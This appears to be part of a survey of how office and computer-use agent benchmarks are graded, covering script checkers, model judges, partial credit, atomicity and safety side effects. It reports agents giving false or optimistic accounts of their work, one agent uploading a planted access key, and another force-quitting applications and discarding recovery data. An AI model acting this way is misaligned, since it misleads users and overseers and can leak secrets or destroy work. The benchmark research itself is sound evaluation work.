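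The wording of a message should be checked less strictly than its recipients, because many different messages can do the same job. "Thursday at 3" and "15:00 on the 18th" may both be right, and a script that looks for only one will reject the other. But loose searches can accept wrong answers. In the EmailBench task about unread mail, one check ignores case when it searches for Kenneth Lay's surname, so the word "delay" would satisfy it. Replies usually quote the message they answer, so a script that searches the whole text for a meeting date may find it in the quotation even if the agent never wrote it. Scripts are better suited to checking recipients, attachments and times, while a model judge can check whether the new text says what the user wanted.

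## Using a model to judge the work

A script can check that a report fills two pages and contains the word "budget", but not whether the report answers the manager's question, an apology to a customer sounds sincere, or a slide looks crowded. A benchmark needs a person or a model judge to assess those qualities, and people are too slow and expensive to grade every run of every new model.

### What the judge can see

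A judge can't be more accurate than its evidence allows, and every kind of evidence leaves something out:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the agent believes it did | Mistakes the agent didn't notice |
| The last screenshot | The window that is open at the end | Earlier steps, other files, hidden settings |
| The full trajectory | Each action and the screen after it | Whether the program saved the result |
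| The finished file | Saved content and formatting | Sent messages, changed settings, missing permission |
| The live machine | Files, databases and open programs | Anything that no longer exists, such as a moved file's original location |

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, give the example of an agent that types the correct formula in LibreOffice Calc but closes the window before saving the file. Every screenshot looks right, but the formula is missing when the user opens the file.

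The agent's own account is even less reliable, because it is often optimistic. An agent may report that it entered a value when it edited the wrong cell. Suh and colleagues therefore use a model that describes the change between two screenshots without knowing the task. If the model knew that the agent meant to save a file, it might assume that the agent had saved it.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the evidence given to a judge affects its accuracy on OSWorld tasks. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge throughout and compared its verdicts with human ones. For an agent that also used Sonnet 4.5, the judge assessed 73.8% of runs correctly when given only the last screenshot and 83.7% when given the last 15. Adding the agent's actions and comments raised this to 84.7%, but for a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same addition lowered accuracy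 from 86.7% to 85.3%. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

### The judges of 2025

Early results for judges were poor. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. None of the 12 judges tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Scripts, by contrast, rejected many valid runs.

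Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. With *p*, *m* and *f* as before (the true completion rate, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate), it is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A judge that wrongly passes 10% of failed tasks and wrongly fails 10% of completed ones has a precision of 90% if the agent completes half its tasks, but only 69% if the agent completes a fifth of them. The agents in that study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so low completion rates may explain part of the poor result.

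*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tested models as judges of desktop work. Its 272 runs come from OSWorld, and 104 of them use Writer, Calc, Impress or Thunderbird. People labelled each run, counting it as a failure if it left harmful changes the user would have to repair. The judges were mostly general-purpose open models that received screenshots but couldn't open files. In a sample of 53 wrong verdicts, 35.8% came from faulty reasoning and 30.2% from misreading the screen.

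The team got its best results by asking for several verdicts with different models and prompts, and requiring them to be unanimous. 89.8% of the runs this method passed were real successes, and 93.3% of the runs it failed were real failures. The sample leaves out impossible tasks, tasks that either no agent or nearly every agent completed, and runs of 25 steps or more, so accuracy on long office jobs could be quite different.

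### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft Research introduced a more elaborate judge in April 2026. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, call it the Universal Verifier, though they built and tested it on web tasks. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone. It hasn't seen the run, so it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent happened to do.
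2. The system rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keeps the most relevant few for each criterion.
3. A model notes what those screenshots show about the criterion.
4. The system drops any criterion whose condition didn't arise. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria applies.
5. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions, then scores it again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A gap between the two scores can expose a false claim.
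6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. The result is the process score.
7. Another judgment decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This is the outcome score, which is simply yes or no.
8. Finally, a model classifies the agent's mistakes and finds the step where each one happened.

The matching in step 2 is the main difference between this judge and two earlier ones, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge. WebVoyager's judge receives up to 30 screenshots at once, and WebJudge selects screenshots for the task as a whole. Both can miss a brief but important change on the screen.

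The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. It doesn't penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site demands a login can get full marks for process but fails on outcome. An office agent that writes the right email while the mail server is down would be scored the same way. For a benchmark of completed work, the outcome score is the one that matters. The process score is more useful to developers who want to know whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure.

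An agent that causes an unrequested side effect, such as buying a warranty, almost always fails on outcome but loses only some process points, depending on how serious the side effect is. The outcome standard is otherwise fairly forgiving and allows, for example, rounding $5.95 to $6.

### How a rubric goes wrong

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their verifier's improvement in agreement with people. To see why rubrics matter, suppose a user asks for a one-page PDF summary of the third-quarter sales sheet, or of the second-quarter sheet if the third is missing. The third-quarter sheet exists, and the agent's only mistake is writing two pages instead of one. A sound rubric might give 2 points for using the right sheet, 4 for correct figures, 2 for the length and 2 for the PDF format. The agent earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.80.

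A model writing this rubric might add 2 points for a chart the user never asked for. The score then falls from 8 of 10 to 8 of 12, or 0.67. If the rubric also counts 2 points for using the second-quarter sheet, the score is 8 of 14, or 0.57. Rosset and colleagues count a human process score as a success if it is at least 0.8, so either fault would turn a pass into a fail.

Overlapping criteria can penalize the same mistake twice. If one criterion tests total sales and another tests the growth rate calculated from that total, an agent that gets the total wrong loses points on both. A fairer rubric would test whether the agent calculated the growth rate correctly from the total it had.

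### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges with human verdicts on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table covers outcome verdicts. It includes Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

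| Judge and model | False positives, in-house | False negatives, in-house | κ, in-house | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase | κ, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
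| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract reports a false-positive rate near zero for the Universal Verifier, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. Much of that difference comes from the newer model. When all three judges use GPT-5.2, the false-positive rates on the in-house set are 1% for the Universal Verifier, 10% for WebVoyager and 7% for WebJudge. The Universal Verifier's design still helps, because it has the highest κ on both sets. Its κ of 0.58 on the Browserbase runs is about as high as the agreement between two human annotators (0.53–0.57).

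The verifier's main weakness is that it rejects about three in ten successful runs. At the in-house error rates, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks would score about 55%.

These rates, like those of WordEval's checker, may not hold for other agents. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager's own tasks, but at the false-negative rates in the table, even a perfect agent would score lower than that. WebVoyager's original judge passed 90.6%.

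Human agreement with a judge also depends on whether people have read its reasoning. The Browserbase annotators gave their own verdicts first and then reviewed the verifier's. After the review, κ rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and the share of annotator-passed runs that the verifier had rejected fell from 62% to 35%. Nearly all the verdicts that annotators changed went from success to failure, after the verifier flagged a problem they had missed. Many of these changes are probably right, but a confident explanation can also sway a person who is unsure.

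The larger limitation for office work is that all of these runs took place on websites. The verifier uses screenshots and actions, so it could easily pass a spreadsheet whose formula was never saved.

### Judges that inspect the machine

Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a judge that can open files and operate programs itself. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans. If these aren't enough to judge the work, it checks earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or Python code, or uses the mouse and keyboard to inspect a program.

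VAGEN agreed with the human verdicts on 92.9% of the Sonnet 4.5 agent's runs and 93.4% of the UI-TARS agent's runs. On the Sonnet 4.5 runs, it was 8.2 percentage points better than the best judge that only read the record of the run, and 5.6 points better than ProRe, an earlier judge that also inspects the machine. All the judges used the same model, so the gain comes from the method. VAGEN's precision was 94.0% for Sonnet 4.5, the stronger agent, and 88.5% for UI-TARS, which fits the formula above.

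VAGEN relied more on mouse and keyboard control than on the command line. In a test scored against OSWorld's scripts, removing mouse and keyboard control cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 79.4%, while removing commands and Python cut it only to 82.0%. But this kind of checking takes many steps, with VAGEN averaging 17.4, compared with 28.5 for the agent that did the task.

A judge that operates the machine can also change the evidence, for example by saving a document that the agent left unsaved. The completion judge of Suh and colleagues avoids most of this risk by using read-only tools. It can list folders, read files, query databases and take screenshots, with a limit of 30 tool calls and five minutes. It can also decline to give a verdict if the evidence no longer exists.

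A human annotator agreed with this judge on 16 of 19 OSWorld runs. The judge had marked all 19 as failures, so the result measures only how often its rejections were right. In two of its three mistakes, it read old values from saved files. This is the reverse of the unsaved formula case, and to avoid both errors a judge has to compare the saved file with the open program.

Suh and colleagues use this judge and the one that reads screenshots to decide whether an automated procedure for a recurring task is ready to use. On OSWorld, the pair accepted only 35–40% of the procedures that later succeeded in all three runs. This strictness is tolerable here because a wrong rejection mainly leads to another round of revision, but in a benchmark it would make an agent's score much too low. These figures measure the judges' accuracy but do not show how much the read-only tools add to it.

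The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, combines live inspection with a rubric written before scoring. If a task requires exporting a workbook to PDF, the evaluator checks the run's record for the export command, confirms that the PDF exists, and opens it to see whether the contents match the workbook. The evaluator saves evidence of the final state before it touches anything and keeps a separate log of its own actions, so that nobody mistakes its changes for the agent's.

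The gains NorthCUA highlights are for the agents it trained, so they don't measure what the evaluator contributes. Its training choices are still informative. It uses runs judged successful for broad early training, but relies on executable checks in the later stages, where it needs verified outcomes.

### Judge or script?

The best argument for a model judge is that it can accept a solution nobody expected. For example, on Word files, the agent judge rejected fewer good documents than WordEval's own checker. A judge can also grade a new task without someone first writing a script for it.

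Scripts are cheaper to run and give the same verdict each time. They are also harder to persuade, because a script that reads cell D5 ignores the agent's confident closing message. (An agent can still fool a careless script, as with the search for the string "openpyxl".)

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reject model judges in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, mainly because the models keep changing. If a benchmark replaces its judge, its old and new scores may no longer be comparable. The WebVoyager results support this concern. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut in-house false positives from 45% to 10% but raised false negatives from 24% to 44%, so an agent's score could change even if its work didn't. Keeping the old model would avoid this, but only while its provider offers it.

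Model judges are no longer limited to 70% precision, at least on short desktop tasks. The case for using them is weaker for long documents and workbooks, where a verdict may depend on dozens of details and takes people much more work to validate.

### Rubrics that run as code

OmegaUse-OfficeVal, which Baidu released in July 2026, turns rubrics for long office jobs into scripts. Its 100 tasks take a person 2.32 hours on average and mostly produce Word documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. A model drafts each rubric, experts revise it, and a coding agent translates it into a script. The experts then compare their own scores with the script's, item by item, and revise the rubric or the script until the scores are close enough.

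Each task has about two usability checks, such as whether the file opens and remains editable, and about 20 completion items. Completed requirements earn 1, 3 or 5 points according to difficulty, and damage that the user would have to repair loses points. The score is

*U* × max(0, points earned − points lost) / points available,

where *U* is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. A file that earns 14 of 20 points and loses 3 for a broken layout scores 55%. If it also fails to open, it scores zero.

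GLM-5.2 did best of the five models tested, averaging 17.91 out of 100, while the human baseline was 27.79. The comparison somewhat favours people, because at least two people did each task and only the best submission counted, while each model's score comes from a fixed setup. None of the models tested were from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Experts had reviewed the human submissions and sent unsatisfactory ones back for revision, yet the human score was low, and 29% of the best submissions scored zero. The reviewers may have missed serious faults because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, they couldn't check every detail. The scripts may also be too strict. Someone would need to inspect those 29 files to find out, and Baidu's release of the verifier code should make this easier.

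Turning rubrics into code doesn't solve the problem of judging tone or style. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements they couldn't evaluate reliably, so the benchmark leaves out some of the work people would want a model to judge.

### Limiting the judge's share of the score

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, also from July 2026, combine scripts with a judge. The benchmark's 50 office tasks use mixed files such as spreadsheets, PDFs and notes. Scripts check facts such as values, file structure and consistency between files. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about quality, using fixed evidence that the system extracts after the agent stops. If *R* is the share of scripted checks passed and *J* the share of the judge's criteria met, the task's score is

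*wR* + (1 − *w*)*J*,

with a weight *w* between 0.70 and 0.95 that the developers set for each task.

The judge can't change the scripts' verdicts, but it receives them before giving its own. They may help it interpret the work, or they may lead it to score quality lower when the scripts have found factual errors. Cai and colleagues replayed saved submissions to check that the scoring didn't penalize good work. They report no human baseline and no rate of agreement between the judge and people, and they say they haven't quantified the judge's bias.

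Even a small bias in the judge could affect the ranking. In Tencent's agent program, CodeBuddy Code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.37, Tencent's HY-3 scored 82.08 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.96. If the judge wrongly passed one model on an extra tenth of the criteria, that model would gain 3 points on a task with a weight of 0.70 and 0.5 points on one with a weight of 0.95. Both gains are larger than the 0.41-point gap between first and third place.

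## Scoring partly finished work and unwanted changes

If an agent fills in an expense claim correctly except for one amount, the finance office may still send the claim back. A benchmark can count that run as a failure or give credit for the correct parts. The choice can change which agent ranks higher, and neither score necessarily reflects other changes the agent made to the user's files.

### Two scores from the same checkpoints

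A checkpoint is one separately scored condition within a task, such as the right total on the claim. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of checkpoint *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not. The task's partial score is

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

which is the weight of the checkpoints met divided by the weight of all of them. A benchmark's partial score is the average over its tasks. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint, so a single small error makes a task count as zero.

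An agent's average partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it fully completes. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial score is 95%, but it meets all 27 only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). To complete half of such tasks, it would have to meet each checkpoint about 97.5% of the time.

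Missed checkpoints, like wrong cells in a spreadsheet, tend to cluster rather than occur independently. This raises binary completion for a given partial score, often by a lot. The best agent in the launch results of OSWorld 2.0 had a partial score of 54.8%. If each task had 27 independent checkpoints, each passed at that rate, the agent would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. It actually completed 20.6% of tasks.

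A completed task has a partial score of 1, so the two published figures also show how far an agent got on the tasks it didn't finish. If *P* is the partial score and *B* is binary completion, the average score on unfinished tasks is

(*P* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

### An expense claim with 493 steps

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when agents were close to saturating the original benchmark. It has 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Of these, 13 require Writer, 12 require WPS Presentation, 10 require Calc, and 14 require a simulated mail service. Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The checker tests all of them on the final state, regardless of order, so the agent can choose how to do the task.

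In one task, the user wants to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford. The company's travel policy is open in Writer, the receipts are in the mailbox, and the charges are in an online bank account. The policy gives an account code for each type of expense. The agent has to pick the total of $2,353.99 from one Airbnb receipt, which first lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes. The employee number appears only in an earlier claim.

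While the agent is working, a new email changes one of the figures. The agent has to notice the email, revise its plan and recheck what it has already entered. It also has to spot an inconsistency in the evidence and ask a simulated user about it.

*OSWorld 2.0* follows one run of this task through 493 steps in five applications. The agent wrote a script to put together three attachments, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim. It scored 0.76 because it got some location details for the daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments. That seems a fair measure of how much work it did, but the claim has already gone to the approver, so the user has to correct it there instead of finishing a draft.

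### Checking 27 conditions per task

Checkers are more likely to make mistakes on long tasks, so XLANG Lab tested each task in three stages. First, a coding agent wrote unit tests, which are short programs that run the scoring code on expected solutions. Two people then independently did the whole task and checked that the instruction was solvable and that the checkpoints covered the main work with sensible weights. Finally, several strong agents attempted the task, and the team searched their runs for solutions the task's author had not foreseen. The team made revisions when there were disagreements and removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

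The reviewers looked for checkers that would accept wrong results. In a task about finding the shortest walking route, for example, a checker that tests only the stops would also accept a driving route. The reviewers also looked for good work that lost points over harmless differences in formatting.

Scripts do most of the scoring. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, determines 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any one task. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a stated requirement. In a test on 20 tasks, it agreed with people on 98.5% of these questions.

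Some faults still got through. In a visa-application task, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the difficult part correctly but lost points because the checker standardized values incorrectly. The team also labelled 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs, and 46 of GPT-5.5's, as plausibly affected by a mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or the checker recorded. These counts are not error rates, because the label includes environment problems such as expired sessions and doesn't mean that the verdict was wrong. They are still high enough to warrant a closer look at individual failures.

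As with OfficeEval's long lists of criteria, even rare faults in individual checkpoints would lower binary completion far more than the partial score.

### The launch results

These are the results with up to 500 steps per task. The formula above gives the average on unfinished tasks. The three strongest models could make several tool calls in one step.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
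|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% | $3.80 |

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the original benchmark. Its much lower score here probably has more to do with the length of the tasks than with trouble clicking. XLANG Lab found that agents lost track of stated requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

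GPT-5.5 completed about six fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, but its partial score was 0.6 points higher because it got further on the tasks it left unfinished. Chance could explain either gap, so the comparison is weak evidence for choosing between them. If the gaps are real, someone who plans to review and complete the work might prefer GPT-5.5, while someone who wants to hand over the whole job would prefer Opus 4.7.

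The same divergence appears within one model, Sonnet 4.6, at different levels of reasoning effort. On an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, its partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, but its binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

### Scores since the launch

The launch results were out of date within months. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.33% binary completion and a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 39.25% and 69.56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 27.34% and 62.72%.

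The leaderboard also lists Opus 5 with the same settings at 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation for the difference. The higher completion rate doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, which suggests that 11 tasks had no score. If those 11 counted as failures, the rate would be 39.8%, so missing scores may explain part of the gap between the two entries but not all of it.

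Differences between versions of OSWorld 2.0 may explain more of the variation in reported scores. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading. OpenAI reports results on a subset that runs offline, and Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for its run of Claude Fable 5.1. Steel.dev lists that run at 41.7% binary and 77.9% partial. An account of a September talk by Mengqi Yuan, the lead author of *OSWorld 2.0*, gives the same model scores above 45% binary and above 60% partial.

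The newest figures leave out binary completion altogether. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, gives partial scores on the offline tasks of a later version, OSWorld 2.1:

| Model | Partial score, OSWorld 2.1 offline tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
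| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% could reflect very different completion rates. If it averaged 60% on the tasks it didn't finish, as Opus 5 did in its better entry, it completed about 73% of tasks. If it averaged 80%, it completed less than 47%. That difference matters a lot to a user deciding whether to check every result. Epoch AI charts binary completion for OSWorld 2.0 and keeps the partial score in its data file, which seems the better choice now that strong agents finish a large share of tasks.

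### What partial credit measures

Partial credit is most useful when agents complete almost no tasks. XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. None of the four models it analysed completed any of the 17 longest, which take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Pass-or-fail scoring can't rank agents on those tasks or show whether a new version has improved. The checkpoints can do both, and they also show which parts went wrong.

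The weights are harder to defend. According to Yuan, they reflect both how important a checkpoint is to the task and how difficult it is. These can conflict, since copying the final total into a form is easy but essential. Someone has to choose a number, and a different reasonable choice can reverse a ranking. Take a simplified expense claim with four checkpoints and two agents:

| Checkpoint | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
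|---|---|---|---|
| Employee details are right | 1 | Met | Not met |
| All amounts are right | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Receipts are attached | 3 | Met | Met |
| Claim is submitted | 2 | Met | Not met |
| **Partial score with these weights** | | **60%** | **70%** |
| **Partial score with equal weights** | | **75%** | **50%** |

Both agents score zero on binary completion, which depends on the conditions the author listed but not on their weights.

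Equal weights also favour whichever part of a task has the most checkpoints. If the employee's name, number, department and cost centre are separate checkpoints, an agent can earn four points by copying them from an old claim. An agent that does the difficult reconciliation but leaves out those details gets little credit.

A partial score also does not show how far through the task an agent got. Yuan says that agents often pass a hard checkpoint and fail a simple one, for example because they forgot a number they read hundreds of steps earlier. The checker also scores each checkpoint separately, so an agent that gets the beginning wrong can still earn credit for the end. A score of 70% may therefore mean that the last third of the work is missing, or that the work is complete but has errors throughout. Scattered errors can take longer to fix because the user has to find them first.

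### Checks along the way

Some benchmarks give credit for steps completed during the run instead of conditions met at the end. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *WindowsWorld* that scoring only the end result can't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that failed at the first step. Their 181 tasks use common Windows programs, including Excel in 73 tasks, Thunderbird in 72 and Word in 40. About 78% of the tasks involve more than one program, and each task has five intermediate checks on average.

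A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, reads the trajectory τ and decides whether the agent met each check *c*ₖ. If *J* is its verdict, 1 or 0, and *K* is the number of checks, the intermediate score is

(1/*K*) × Σ *J*(τ, *c*ₖ).

The judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on the final state. A model drafts the checks. The pipeline then removes checks that require a particular action, such as clicking a certain button, and keeps conditions such as "the target file is open". People confirm that each remaining condition is necessary for the task, so that an agent can use a menu, a shortcut or another route.

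This approach can credit useful work that doesn't show in the final result, such as finding the right figure on a web page. It can also reward work that doesn't help the user. An agent that opens the correct workbook, reads the correct cell and enters the number in the wrong report may pass two of three checks. On OSWorld 2.0, it would score zero unless some part of the final result was right.

Intermediate checks also rely on a judge that reads screenshots, so they share that method's weaknesses. On 100 tasks, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.91 for the intermediate checks and 0.83 for the final result. The judge therefore ranks runs much as people do, but it could still be consistently too generous. Every agent tested completed less than 21% of the tasks that involved several programs, so the intermediate score is a sensible addition.

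### Work that must be done wholly or not at all

Partial credit assumes that part of a job is worth something, which is usually true for documents but often false for records. If a user asks for consistent formatting in ten chapters and the agent finishes eight, the user has only two left to format. But a bank transfer that leaves one account and never reaches the other is worse than no transfer, which is why databases treat such a change as atomic, meaning that either all of it happens or none of it does.

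Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, apply this idea to computer-use agents. Their 28 Windows tasks include adding a patient in dental software, setting up payroll and exporting a report as a PDF. Experts from healthcare, administration and other fields confirmed that 18 of the tasks resemble real work. The benchmark compares what the agent reported with what its checker found, which gives four outcomes:

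- A valid success: the agent reports success, and the result is right.
- An invalid success: the agent reports success, but the result is wrong or something else has changed.
- A valid failure: the agent doesn't complete the task and leaves the monitored data in an acceptable state, usually unchanged.
- An invalid failure: the agent doesn't complete the task and leaves unwanted changes behind.

An invalid success can be worse than a failure. In one run, the agent added a new dental patient, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Nearly every field may have been right, so a partial score could still be high. In a real practice, the error could stay hidden until an insurer rejected a bill, whereas a missing patient record would be obvious at the next appointment.

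The table gives the number of tasks with each outcome when the agents had step-by-step instructions written by experts:

| Model | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
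| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Reintjes and colleagues define atomicity as the share of outcomes that are valid, whether the agent succeeds or fails. GPT-5.4 has an atomicity of 100% but completed only one of the 28 tasks, so ranking agents by atomicity alone would put an almost useless agent first. The tasks include opening a code editor and saving a text file, so GPT-5.4's failures seem more likely to come from a problem with its connection to the test software than from caution.

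How much weight to give completed tasks versus damage depends on how serious the errors are. If a valid success saves the user one hour and an invalid outcome takes *k* hours to find and repair, Opus 4.6 saves 22 − 3*k* hours over the 28 tasks and GPT-5.4 saves one hour. Opus 4.6 is therefore the better choice if *k* is less than 7. A misnamed PDF probably takes less than seven hours to find and repair, but an error in a patient record may take longer.

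The counts are small, with one run per task, and "invalid" doesn't only mean damage. Eleven of the 28 tasks only involve opening a program, looking something up or doing a sum. A wrong answer to one of these counts as an invalid success even if nothing on the computer changed. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier.

An agent can complete fewer tasks without causing more damage. When a model wrote the instructions from a screen recording, Opus 4.6's valid successes fell from 22 to 14, but its invalid outcomes stayed at three because the extra failures left the monitored data intact.

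### Comparing the computer before and after

LegacyWorld finds unwanted changes much as Agent-Diff does, by comparing snapshots taken before and after each run. Its scripts compare database rows, lists of files, and hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents). Like WordEval's preservation checks, they detect changes only in what the benchmark's developers chose to monitor.

A strict before-and-after rule, which requires a failed run to leave everything unchanged, makes sense for payroll. But if an agent correctly formatted only eight of the ten chapters, the rule would count those eight as damage.

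OSWorld 2.0 runs additional checks for serious side effects on some tasks and publishes the results in separate safety reports. There are eight kinds of check. One is for corrupted, overwritten or deleted documents, and another is for passwords or keys in files the agent has published. The others are for excessive disk use, leftover background processes, and several kinds of weakened security settings.

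In one task, the agent had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to the code-sharing service GitLab. XLANG Lab had planted a fake access key in one of the project's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the key, used the file to work out how the program ran, and uploaded the file with the rest of the project. It met every checkpoint and scored 1.0, and the leak appeared only in the safety report.

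Some dangerous behaviour leaves no trace that such a check could detect. While adding a 3D logo to a slide deck, GPT-5.5 repeatedly force-quit every LibreOffice process. When LibreOffice then offered to recover the open presentation, the agent discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice at a second prompt. This may be harmless on a test machine, but on a user's computer it could destroy unsaved work in other documents. XLANG Lab found the problem by reading the trajectory. GPT-5.5 forcibly closed applications in 11 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 12.

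### Whether harm should lower the main score

The main score counts the run in which the agent leaked the key as a completed task, though a user would probably not call it a success. Most leaderboard readers will never open the safety report. Developers also tend to optimize the score that people compare, so they have less reason to prevent leaks if leaking a key doesn't lower that score.

OSWorld 2.0 lowers the main score for some unwanted changes. In a video task, the user wanted black boxes over the spiders and no other changes, and an agent lost points for covering too much of the background. The benchmark appears to count damage to the requested work in the main score and put wider damage in the safety report. The two can be hard to separate in office files. If an agent fixes one worksheet but breaks another that depends on it, the user still has a broken workbook.

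A partial score that includes harm can understate it if all checkpoints have equal weight. If leaking a key fails one more checkpoint in a task that has 27, the score falls from 100% to 96%, the same drop that a small formatting error could cause. Under binary completion, failing that checkpoint fails the whole task. Developers could subtract a larger penalty, as ClawsBench does when it gives harmful runs a negative score, but they would have to decide how many correct fields a leaked key should cancel out.

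There are other reasons to score completion and safety separately. OSWorld 2.0 has safety checks for only some of its tasks, so a combined score would penalize harm only on those tasks. A false alarm could also fail a task that the agent completed properly. For example, an agent might leave a program running because the user will need it next, and a check for leftover processes could count this as harm. Finally, a low combined score wouldn't show whether an agent was incapable or careless, and these problems need different fixes.

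Publishing two completion rates would avoid most of these problems. One would count every task in which the agent met all the checkpoints, and the other would count only those in which it also passed every safety check. The run with the leaked key would count toward the first rate but not the second, so nobody would have to decide how heavily to weight the leak. Harm in failed runs needs its own count, as in LegacyWorld's table, because an agent can also delete a file without completing anything.

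## Unclear and impossible requests

In one OSWorld task, the user wants "the first textbox" aligned right on slide 3, centred on slide 4 and aligned left on slide 5. "Align" could refer to the text inside the box or to the box's position on the slide. Two of the slides also group several text boxes together, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group.

Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about this task. One found it fatally ambiguous. The other thought that "align" more naturally refers to text, and that the best guess was to align the text in the top box of each group, which is what the task's author intended. When the reviewers compared notes on other tasks, they found that people who knew the usual standards for slides, images or code better were less likely to call an instruction hopelessly unclear. Ambiguity is therefore hard to count, because it depends partly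 on the reader.

### How much ambiguity affects scores

Ambiguity could affect more than 28% of the original OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI suggests 28% as the upper limit because people completed about 72% of the tasks, but people can complete an ambiguous task by guessing what it means. If every ambiguous task had two equally likely readings, and people chose between them at random and made no other mistakes, a 28% failure rate would mean that 56% of the tasks were ambiguous.

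The 28% is an upper limit on the share of tasks that people failed because of ambiguity. The real share is probably lower, since Epoch AI assumes that low motivation and broken tasks caused some of the failures.

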